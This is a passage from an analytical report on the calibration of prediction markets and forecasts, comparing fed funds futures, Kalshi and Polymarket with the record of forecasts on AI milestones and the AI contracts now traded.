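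The error of 2 basis points is rounded, and if the unrounded error were 2.5, the limit would be slightly below even odds. Still, an analyst who rounded the futures rate to the nearest possible decision would probably also have had a perfect record.

A perfect record over 28 meetings also does not rule out a true hit rate just above 90%. A forecaster whose favorite wins 90% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 28 in a row right.

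The calibration test measures where each result fell within its forecast distribution. If the distributions are right, about 10% of results should land in the lowest tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. Results will cluster in the middle if the distributions are too wide. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as uneven as the observed one.

Diercks and colleagues ran two versions of the test, one based on the largest departure from an even spread and the other on the average squared departure. For the fed funds rate, the p-values were 0.25 and 0.28 on the day of the meeting, and 0.52 and 0.62 28 days before it. All are well above the usual 0.05 threshold, so they found no evidence of miscalibration. For unemployment and overall inflation, the same tests gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.06. Low values of both occurred slightly more often than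 the forecasts implied, which could reflect traders paying for protection against bad news.

With so few rate decisions, the test could easily miss an error of several percentage points. It also works better for inflation, which can take many values, than for the Fed's choice among a few steps. When nearly all the probability is on one step, where the result falls in the distribution depends largely on how the analyst spreads the probability across that step. The evidence is consistent with good calibration on Kalshi a month before the meeting, but it doesn't test the calibration of futures.

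### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

News reports allow a rough check of futures against some recent decisions. In September 2026, the committee raised rates for the first time since 2023. Futures had put the odds of a hike at 93% the day before, according to *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026).

The odds of a September rate hike had swung widely before that. At the end of July, Southeast AgNET's *What to Look for Ahead of Sept. Federal Reserve Board Meeting* (2026) reported FedWatch odds of 81%. Two weeks later, *The Odds for a September Fed Rate Hike Plunged to 25%* (Duprey, 2026) attributed its figure to unspecified "betting markets". Babypips (2026) reported FedWatch odds near 50% in early September, and *With Just 5 Days to Next FOMC Meeting* (Duprey, 2026) put the odds above 85% after a new inflation report.

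| Days before the decision | Reported chance of a rise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 81% | 0.04 |
| 31 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 12 | About 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | Over 85% | About 0.02 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.005 |

This example covers only one meeting, and the sources of the odds may differ, but it shows how much the choice of date can matter. A forecaster who said 60% throughout would have had a squared error of 0.16, much lower than the market's error a month before the meeting and much higher than its error on the eve.

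Eight days before the next decision, in October, Southeast AgNET's *CME FedWatch Estimations* (2026) put the chance of another rise at 15%. The committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged, as EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026) reported.

Comparisons with skilled forecasters suggest that futures could be more accurate further from the meeting. The company Good Judgment sells predictions by its "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis in which the Superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Before the Fed cut rates at its December 2025 meeting, the Superforecasters gave a 99% chance of a cut. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) acknowledges that futures had caught up by then, after showing consistently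 lower odds.

The company stands to gain from these results, and two years contain only 16 scheduled Fed meetings. In its larger comparison with Polymarket, *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski scored daily forecasts for 25 meetings of four central banks and found an average Brier score of 0.102 for the Superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket. These scores are averages over all the days before each meeting, so they are consistent with a nearly perfect record on the eve, when forecasters have little left to disagree about.

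### Why prices are accurate close to a meeting

Fed officials have already disclosed much of what futures predict. Emmons and colleagues describe several examples. In August 2003, the Fed committed to keeping policy loose for a "considerable period". In May 2004, it signaled that its first rate increase in four years was coming, and from June it promised to raise rates at a "measured pace". Traders who believed these statements needed little else to predict the next decision.

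Officials can also see the market's odds. If they think traders have misunderstood them, they can give a speech before the meeting to avoid a surprise. The smaller errors after 1994 fit this explanation, since the committee began announcing its decisions immediately after meetings that year, although other things also changed.

September 2026 partly tested how well futures predict decisions without guidance from the Fed, because its chairman, Kevin Warsh, was refusing to give any. Traders were unsure until quite late, but they did have a signal from another Fed official, Christopher Waller, who had said that the August inflation figures would sway his vote, as Babypips noted. The odds jumped when those figures came out five days before the decision. For an AI milestone, there may be nobody who can give such a signal, because a company can announce a release date but can't decide in advance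 whether its model will pass a difficult test.

Repetition also helps traders, who face nearly the same question about the same committee eight times a year, with few possible answers, and soon find out whether they were right. The largest errors came when this experience was least useful, such as during the emergency cuts of 2008 and the downturns that Schmeling and colleagues studied. Many AI questions resemble those cases more than an ordinary meeting, since a first major AI law or a new capability has few precedents.

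Large sums also depend on the price. In September 2019, traders held about 2.1 million fed funds futures contracts, so by CME Group's figures each basis point was worth nearly $90 million in total. An error of 10 percentage points in the probability of a standard cut would therefore have misallocated over $220 million between buyers and sellers. Banks, funds and companies hedge with the contracts. Other contracts depend on the same interest rate, so if two contracts imply different decisions, a trader can buy one and sell the other. *The Dollar Ahead of FOMC Target Rate Changes* reports that even exchange rates tend to move in the right direction in the two days before a rate change.

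Trading volume alone probably doesn't explain the futures' accuracy. The average error four weeks ahead was already about 2 basis points in the years before the financial crisis, when trading was only about a fifth as heavy, although CME Group suggests that growth in trading has improved the forecasts.

Kalshi has predicted rate decisions well, but its traders can look up the futures price first, so its success doesn't show that a much smaller exchange can do just as well on its own. Good Judgment says that Polymarket's odds for the December 2025 meeting simply tracked those from CME futures. If so, part of event exchanges' accuracy on rate decisions comes from the larger futures market, and traders in AI contracts have no such market to copy.

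## Calibration on event exchanges, by subject and time to settlement

Event exchanges list contracts on many subjects under much the same rules, so their trade data can show whether prices that are well calibrated on one subject are also well calibrated on another. On Kalshi, in the week before settlement, prices on financial questions roughly matched how often the events happened, but prices on political questions were much too close to 50%.

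The main evidence comes from Le, who analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts. About 65 million of the trades were on Kalshi, starting in July 2021, and the rest were on Polymarket, starting in March 2023. Both records end in December 2025. Le grouped the Kalshi trades by subject and time to settlement and estimated a calibration slope for each group. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

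| Time to settlement | Finance | Politics | Sports | Crypto | Weather | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 0.96 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 1–3 hours | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 3–6 hours | 1.03 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 6–12 hours | 0.97 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 12–24 hours | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
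| 24–48 hours | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Over 1 month | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

The calibration figure for finance is near 1 for most of the last week before settlement, and 1.42 and 1.20 at longer horizons. The figure for politics is above 1.3 in every period but one and reaches 1.83. Fees don't explain the difference, since they averaged about 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract in every subject.

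The finance column is only weak evidence about the Fed. It combines interest rates with stock indexes and economic indicators. Half of the column's trades of 11 to 100 contracts came in the last half hour before settlement, which suggests bets on where an index would close rather than on the FOMC. Diercks and colleagues found no sign of miscalibration in Kalshi's rate distributions. Their test is more direct but covers far fewer events.

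### What a slope does to a price

If the intercept a in the calibration equation is zero, the corrected probability is

p* = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

Take a political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before settlement. With a slope of 1.83, the odds rise from 2.33 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1, and the probability from 70% to about 83%. The same price means something different in other parts of the table:

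| Contract trading at 70 cents | Slope | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 83% |
| Finance, 2 days to 1 week | 1.07 | 71% |
| Finance, 1 week to 1 month | 1.42 | 77% |
| Finance, over 1 month | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather, under 1 hour | 0.69 | 64% |

A full correction also includes the intercept. In politics the intercepts average almost zero, but they are typically 0.2 above or below it, enough to turn 83% into 79% or 85%.

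The 83% also depends on how the trades are weighted. The slopes in the table weight each trade by its number of contracts. When Le weighted all trades equally, the political slope for the period between two days and a week before settlement fell by 0.54, to about 1.29. With that slope, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 75%, so more than half of the 13-point correction comes from giving large trades more weight.

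Large political trades on Kalshi took place at less well-calibrated prices. The calibration slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Economists usually expect the opposite, because someone with good information has a reason to bet more. Time to settlement doesn't explain the gap, since large trades tended to come closer to settlement, when prices should be better calibrated. The gap remained when Le resampled whole events instead of single trades, but its size became very uncertain (95% interval 0.12 to 1.80). On Polymarket the estimated gap was about half as large, and it could have been zero once Le allowed for correlation between trades in the same contract. Sports showed no such gap on either exchange. Le offers no firm explanation, so it would be unwise to assume that large trades in AI contracts make prices either better or worse.

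Le also used a simpler measure of calibration, grouping trades into ten price bands and averaging the gaps between the price and how often the event happened. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for politics and 1.6 for finance.

Despite this, politics had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119 against 0.156 for finance. The uncertainty term was about 0.24 for both, so easier base rates don't explain the difference. Political prices separated events that happened from events that didn't unusually well (resolution was 0.147, against 0.083 for finance), which outweighed their miscalibration (a reliability term of 0.024). A perfect correction would have lowered the political score to about 0.095. A reader might therefore reasonably prefer political prices for judging which side is likely to win, but would have to correct them before using them as probabilities.

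### Predicting a subject that isn't in the data

To use these results for AI, an analyst would have to predict the slope for a subject that Le didn't study. Le's model gives some indication of how well such predictions work.

The model covers 216 combinations of subject, horizon and trade size. It treats each slope as the sum of effects for horizon, subject and trade size, plus adjustments for how the effects of horizon and trade size differ by subject. Together these account for 87.3% of the variation in slopes. Some of that fit is automatic because the model has 72 parameters. It accounted for about 33% of the variation even when Le shuffled the slopes at random. In a harder test, which predicts each combination from the other 215, the model accounted for 71.5%.

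But the predictions were poor when Le removed a whole subject, which is the result most directly relevant to AI. It's easy to guess how political prices behave a week before settlement from how they behave at other times, but much harder to guess it from sports, crypto and finance. About 54 percentage points of the 87.3% come from terms specific to a subject, which nobody can estimate without data on that subject.

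Suppose the data had contained no political contracts, and an analyst had adjusted political prices using the average slope of the other five subjects between two days and a week before settlement. That average is 1.10, which turns a price of 70 cents into roughly 72%. The estimate from political trades is 83%, so the analyst's figure would have been about 11 percentage points too low.

AI is not one of the six subjects. If AI contracts more than a month from settlement behaved like one of them, a price of 70 cents would imply a probability between 69% (entertainment) and 81% (sports), but the true figure could also fall outside that range. On Polymarket, Le's classification puts technology launches in a leftover group with celebrity events and memes. That group contains 42.5% of the exchange's markets, and the comparison between exchanges omits it.

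A contract on an AI law would presumably count as politics, since Le includes government policy there, but the political slopes may not apply to it. Contracts on the Electoral College had slopes between 1.53 and 2.87, depending on the horizon, and those on the Trump administration had slopes between 0.54 and 1.64. For a Trump administration contract, a 70-cent price could therefore mean a probability anywhere from 61% to 80%. As a guess, an AI bill probably has more in common with the actions of an administration than with a presidential vote in Ohio.

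Calibration may also depend on who is trading. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. If a few skilled traders correct much of the mispricing, a subject they ignore could be badly priced on an exchange that prices other subjects well.

### How far to trust the slopes

The slopes are much less precise than one would expect from the number of trades. When Le treated all trades on the same event as related, the standard errors were roughly 50 times as large as they would be for independent trades, as if only one trade in 2,500 had added new information. The comparison of large and small trades in political markets is based on 850 events.

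When the model accounts for this estimation noise, subject, horizon and trade size explain about 46% of the variation in slopes, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 62%. Politics still stands out clearly, but finance, sports and crypto can't be distinguished from the average. The fall from 1.42 to 1.20 in the finance column is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

Le also excluded every trade below 5 cents or above 95 when fitting the slopes, because a one-cent change near zero or one dollar changes the log-odds greatly. The slopes were therefore not fitted to the prices typical of confident forecasts. On the eve of most FOMC meetings, the favorite trades near or above 95 cents, and a contract on a major AI law passing within a month could easily trade at 3.

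### Long shots

Other researchers have looked closely at those extreme prices, usually to test for the favorite–longshot bias. In this pattern, familiar from horse racing, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little, which corresponds to a calibration slope above 1.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025. The data include the last price before each contract closed and, where possible, prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money after fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A small error in probability can cause most of a loss this large. For example, a 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time loses 40% before fees, although its price is only 2 percentage points too high.

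The bias appeared in the whole sample and at every horizon up to ten days, with no clear trend. Prices became more informative as the close approached, with forecast errors shrinking most on the last day, but their calibration did not improve.

Bürgi and colleagues found much less bias in political contracts than Le did. They fitted a straight line relating a contract's profit to its price, where a steeper line means a stronger bias. The coefficient was 0.022 for politics, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.032 for financial contracts and 0.058 for crypto. Their line for politics implies that a 70-cent contract pays out slightly less than 70% of the time, while Le's slope implies 83%.

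Several differences in method could explain this. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract at most once a day, regardless of how much money was traded, while Le's main slopes give most weight to the largest trades. Two-thirds of the prices in *Makers and Takers* were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more, so these extremes dominate the fitted line and could hide an error in the middle. Le excludes many of those prices. The samples also cover different months and horizons. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but it is safer to say that prices are too close to 50% for heavily traded political contracts at middling prices than for political contracts in general.

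### When the average changes the answer

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated the return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways.

| What counts equally | Average return on long shots | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
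| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. The average return on long shots can be positive when each event counts equally but negative when each contract does. Suppose half of all events have a single long shot, which returns 30% on average, and the other half have ten long shots, which lose 20%. The average event returns 5%, but the average contract loses about 15%, because ten of every eleven contracts belong to the second kind of event. On Polymarket, long shots did tend to have lower returns in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money.

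Counting each event equally is probably better for comparing a forecaster with the market over many separate questions, since otherwise one crowded election could decide the result. The dollar average makes more sense for judging the prices at which most money trades, but its interval is so wide that the true return could be positive.

Returns can also exaggerate how wrong the probabilities are. The average long shot on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents, and in the dollar calculation its price was too high by only 0.23 percentage points. Errors were larger in the middle of the price range. With each contract counted equally, those priced around 35 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than the price implied, and those around 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. These mid-range errors are in the same direction as those Le found in politics, and they matter more for a benchmark than the losses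 on 1-cent contracts.

The results by subject vary just as much:

| Polymarket category | Long-shot return, each contract equal | Long-shot return, each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3%* | −72% |
| Tech | −21% | −19%* |
| Culture | −26% | −19%* |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2%* | +18%* |

*The 95% interval includes zero.

Politics and crypto show the bias whether contracts or dollars are weighted equally, while sports shows it under neither method. Finance looks almost unbiased when contracts are weighted equally but badly biased when dollars are. So even for finance, Le's good result on Kalshi at prices between 5 and 95 cents doesn't guarantee that long shots are priced well on Polymarket.

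Tech is probably the nearest category to AI milestones. Its long shots lost about a fifth of their cost under both methods, and its favorites returned about 0.8%, which is the usual favorite-longshot bias. But the category received only 1.1% of the money, and it covers technology in general.

### Does calibration improve near settlement?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from an older exchange, Intrade. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) studied 1,787 contracts that opened between 2002 and 2007, most of which ran for more than a month. Page and Clemen sorted these into 597 groups of related contracts and drew ten trades from each, so that every group had equal weight, whether it covered a presidential election or an Academy Award.

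Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In politics the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. With Le's equation, the political figures give a slope of about 1.7, close to what Le found on Kalshi two decades later. Since Page and Clemen limited the weight of each election, this agreement is some evidence that large trades aren't the only cause of political underconfidence.

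The bias was stronger for prices more than 100 days from expiry. Page and Clemen attribute this to traders' reluctance to tie up money for a long time. Prices close to expiry were reasonably well calibrated, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found that the bias persisted on Kalshi in the last ten days before expiry.

Le's table broadly supports the link with horizon, as five of the six subjects have slopes of 1.2 or more beyond a month. But part of the pattern comes from comparing different contracts. Many Kalshi contracts last only a day or an hour, so they can't appear in the rows for longer horizons. Le therefore repeated the calculation with 2,859 contracts that traded in all four periods. The political slope was 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 between a day and a week, 1.34 between a week and a month, and 1.63 beyond that. Most of the political bias was present in every period, and it was clearly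 worse only beyond a month.

Polymarket's political prices don't follow the rule. Their slope was 2.08 between two days and a week before settlement, but only 1.08 at more than a month. Le suggests that heavy trading in the days before the 2024 US election may explain the peak. AI legislation often takes many months, so it matters a lot whether 1.08 or Kalshi's 1.73 is the better guide.

Prices can also be miscalibrated close to settlement. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examines contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Two days before the temperature peak, long shots were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before it, favorites priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points. The result was similar whether each event or each city counted equally. By then, traders had better weather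 information and the overall Brier score had improved, but traders had become too confident in the leading outcome. Le's slopes of 0.69 to 0.91 for Kalshi weather contracts in the last day show the same overconfidence.

Sports contracts have a similar problem. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades and found nearly perfect calibration in the middle of a contract's life, but sharp departures from it as expiry approached. Parlays cost more than the prices of their separate bets implied, even when those prices were well calibrated.

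Users can correct for a bias if it is stable, but the evidence for stability is mixed. Page and Clemen found the bias in the first half of their data and tested a simple rule on the second half, buying above 50 cents and selling below. The rule returned 9.55% on average before accounting for the time the money was tied up, so the bias had persisted. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to temperature prices from December to May and applied it to July. The scores improved slightly, but no more than could be explained by chance, partly because the large errors affected only a small share of the prices. That correction was fitted and tested on the same kind of contract, in the same cities, on the same exchange. There would be much less reason to expect a correction fitted to political or financial contracts to work on AI contracts.

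## The record of forecasts and markets on AI milestones and AI policy

The longest record of probabilities for AI events comes from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts without betting money. Its Community Prediction is a time-weighted median of users' forecasts. A second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result further from 50%.

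In 2023, critics used Metaculus's own statistics to argue that the accuracy of its Community Prediction on AI questions was close to chance. They compared Brier scores at different times before Metaculus ruled on each question's outcome.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
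| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

The community's AI forecasts made six months ahead barely beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%, and those made a year ahead did slightly worse.

The one-year figure comes from only 13 questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 70% or 30% on each of them would have an expected score of 0.21 with a standard error of about 0.05, so a score of 0.254 would not be unusual. The rows also cover different questions, because a question that was open for three months has no score for six months ahead. This difference probably explains why the Metaculus Prediction seems to get better as the outcome gets further away.

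Metaculus replied with a larger set of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numerical answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182, averaged over the time each question was open. Metaculus also simulated outcomes on the assumption that every community probability was exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

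The baseline of 0.25 is also easy to beat. In an overlapping set of AI questions, 36.5% of the answers were yes, and forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232. The community's 0.207 is 17% better than 0.25 but only 11% better than 0.232. By the same rough calculation as before, the standard error for 64 questions is about 0.023, so the lead over 0.232 is about one standard error. But nobody knew the 36.5% in advance, so 0.232 is a slightly unfair standard.

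For numerical questions, Metaculus averaged the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts that a numerical forecast implies, such as whether the result will be below 10, below 20 and so on. The community scored 0.096, while treating every value in the range as equally likely would have scored 0.172. In the comments on the post, Metaculus's analyst acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. An older review of the site's AI questions also suggests overconfidence, since only 2 of 16 numerical results fell inside the range that forecasters had given a 50% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%.

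The same review covered 41 questions on whether an AI development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen in time, and 11 did. This suggests forecasters expected progress too soon, but the questions were related, so one slow year for AI could have affected many of them.

Many other questions had no recorded outcome. A person who had written many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later. That is a lot compared with the 64 outcomes in Metaculus's analysis, and nobody knows whether the missing ones would have raised or lowered the score. Some outcomes also depended little on AI's abilities. One question required the result to be submitted to a journal, and nobody had done this even though a system had met the technical requirements.

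### Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result for MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model solved about 50%.

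Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress by the widest margins. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

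A larger tournament had a similar result. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

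Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people. The organizer, AI Digest, recruited them mainly through its monthly newsletter and posts on X. The table gives the higher starting values where OpenAI's o3 model raised them.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
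| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

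The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The RE-Bench result, however, comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

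A median close to the result is encouraging but doesn't test calibration. The survey had only three yes-or-no questions with a clear outcome, all about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, but the sample is only three decisions by one company. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped that category.

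Epoch AI also compared respondents by their long-term views. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected this later. A good record on one-year questions may therefore be little help in judging whose forecasts for 2030 or 2040 to trust.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on which version of it is graded. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, included a forecast of the length of coding tasks that AI could do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project found that progress was 1.04 times as fast as in its central model for the scenario, which makes the forecast look almost perfect. But the group had also published a graph that contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, which makes the forecast look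 much too aggressive.

The most recent large set of settled questions comes from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasting systems. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions from 2026, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them for comparison. AI is only one of the tournament's 17 subjects. If the questions were split equally among subjects, about 17 would be about AI, and about six of those would have professional forecasts.

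### When the pace of progress changes

A past record is useful only if the forecast events still happen about as often as they used to. In AI, that rate can change within months. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, so many people expected real progress to take years. In December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. A forecaster who extended the four-year trend to the end of 2024 would have predicted about 6%.

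A hypothetical example shows how a change in the pace of AI progress affects calibration. Suppose AI systems have been passing 20% of a certain kind of test within a year, and a forecaster gives each test a 20% chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.16. Then the pace doubles. The chance that a test remains unpassed after a year falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so systems now pass 36% of the tests. If the forecaster keeps forecasting 20%, the Brier score rises to 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

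About 24 independent questions would give an even chance of detecting this error, and about 50 would detect it reliably. If each question runs for a year, the pace of progress may have changed again by the time the evidence arrives.

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem. Metaculus users expected more developments to happen by their deadlines than did, while Steinhardt's forecasters expected far too little progress on MATH. In 2025, forecasters were close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Raising the 2025 benchmark forecasts to make up for the miss on MATH would have made the forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse.

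The Fed's behavior also changes, but it faces much the same choice at each meeting, so its older decisions remain useful for judging new forecasts. A 2021 forecast about the MATH benchmark is much less useful for judging a forecast about the best models of 2026.

### AI contracts that trade now

The most heavily traded recurring AI contracts are bets on which company will have the best model at the end of the month. "Best" means first place on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. These contracts settle almost as mechanically as fed funds futures, but a model can win without being the best at coding or science.

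DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists 15 monthly results and the trading volume on each exchange:

| Months | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume per month | Kalshi volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Google | $2.9 million to $36.3 million | $92,000 to $1.5 million |
| February to September 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million to $22.5 million | $56,000 to $3.2 million |
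| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

The median month had about $8.2 million of trading on Polymarket and $471,000 on Kalshi. Kalshi's figure counts every contract as one dollar, even if it traded for two cents, so people spent less than that.

The winner changed only twice across the fifteen monthly results. Someone who always picked the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months. A market could do very well in most of those months just by favoring the current leader, so the prices before the two changes are the useful evidence about calibration.

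In December 2025, before the February change, The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race* reported that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic won both months. The squared errors are 0.55 and 0.42, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But if the prices were accurate probabilities, the chance of Google losing both months would still be between 9%, if the two results were independent, and 26%, if a loss in March guaranteed one in June. The same change of leader caused both misses, so they are weak evidence of bad calibration.

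Kalshi's contracts are harder to use as a benchmark because each one names a particular model. In July, September and October 2026, none of the listed models won. FOMC contracts can cover every possible interest rate, but nobody can list a model that a company hasn't announced. An analyst who scaled the prices of the listed models to add up to 100% would have assigned zero probability to the actual outcome in three of 15 months.

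Small differences in wording matter too. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi checks the leaderboard for the December 2026 contracts at 10 a.m. on the last day of the month, and Polymarket checks it at noon. Under the rules in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, an earlier contract paid out if a company's model was alone in first place on any day before the deadline. A company can lead mid-month and lose the lead before the last day, so the prices of "any day" and last-day contracts can't be compared directly.

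Other contracts are bets on whether a company will release a model by a certain date. In late March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *AI race prediction markets* listed $525,000 of trading on the release date of DeepSeek V4 and $84,000 on that of Gemini 3.5. Popular releases attract much more. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reports nearly $10 million in bets on one OpenAI model.

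Release dates depend on decisions that people inside a company may already have made, so prices can move quickly when information gets out. At the end of March, traders gave GPT-5.5 a 58% chance of release by the end of April. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported that traders put the chance at 98.9% one week before the deadline, up from an earlier 89%. By then, a leak from OpenAI's coding tool had suggested the release was near. Accurate forecasts at 98.9% would therefore be weak evidence of how well traders can predict a release before a leak.

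Contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, are much smaller. One Polymarket contract pays out if OpenAI announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. In June 2026, Struct's trading data page *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed a total volume of $78,000 from 504 traders, an average trade of about $23, and liquidity of $9,139. For comparison, Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counted 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures and found a median volume of $82,000.

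The AGI contract also depends on an announcement, which a company might make for publicity or avoid for legal reasons. Early in 2025, Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and Kalshi gave 24%. Manifold, where people bet play money, gave a 14% chance that AGI would actually exist before 2026. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025, but one outcome doesn't show whether 27% was too high.

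All of these contracts are far smaller than fed funds futures. In September 2019, nearly $90 million was at stake in fed funds futures for each basis point, about 11 times the total trading in the median month of Polymarket's best-model contract. The comparison is rough because the first number measures open positions and the second measures trades. Banks have a reason to hedge against changes in interest rates, but few businesses would need to hedge against a change at the top of Arena's leaderboard.

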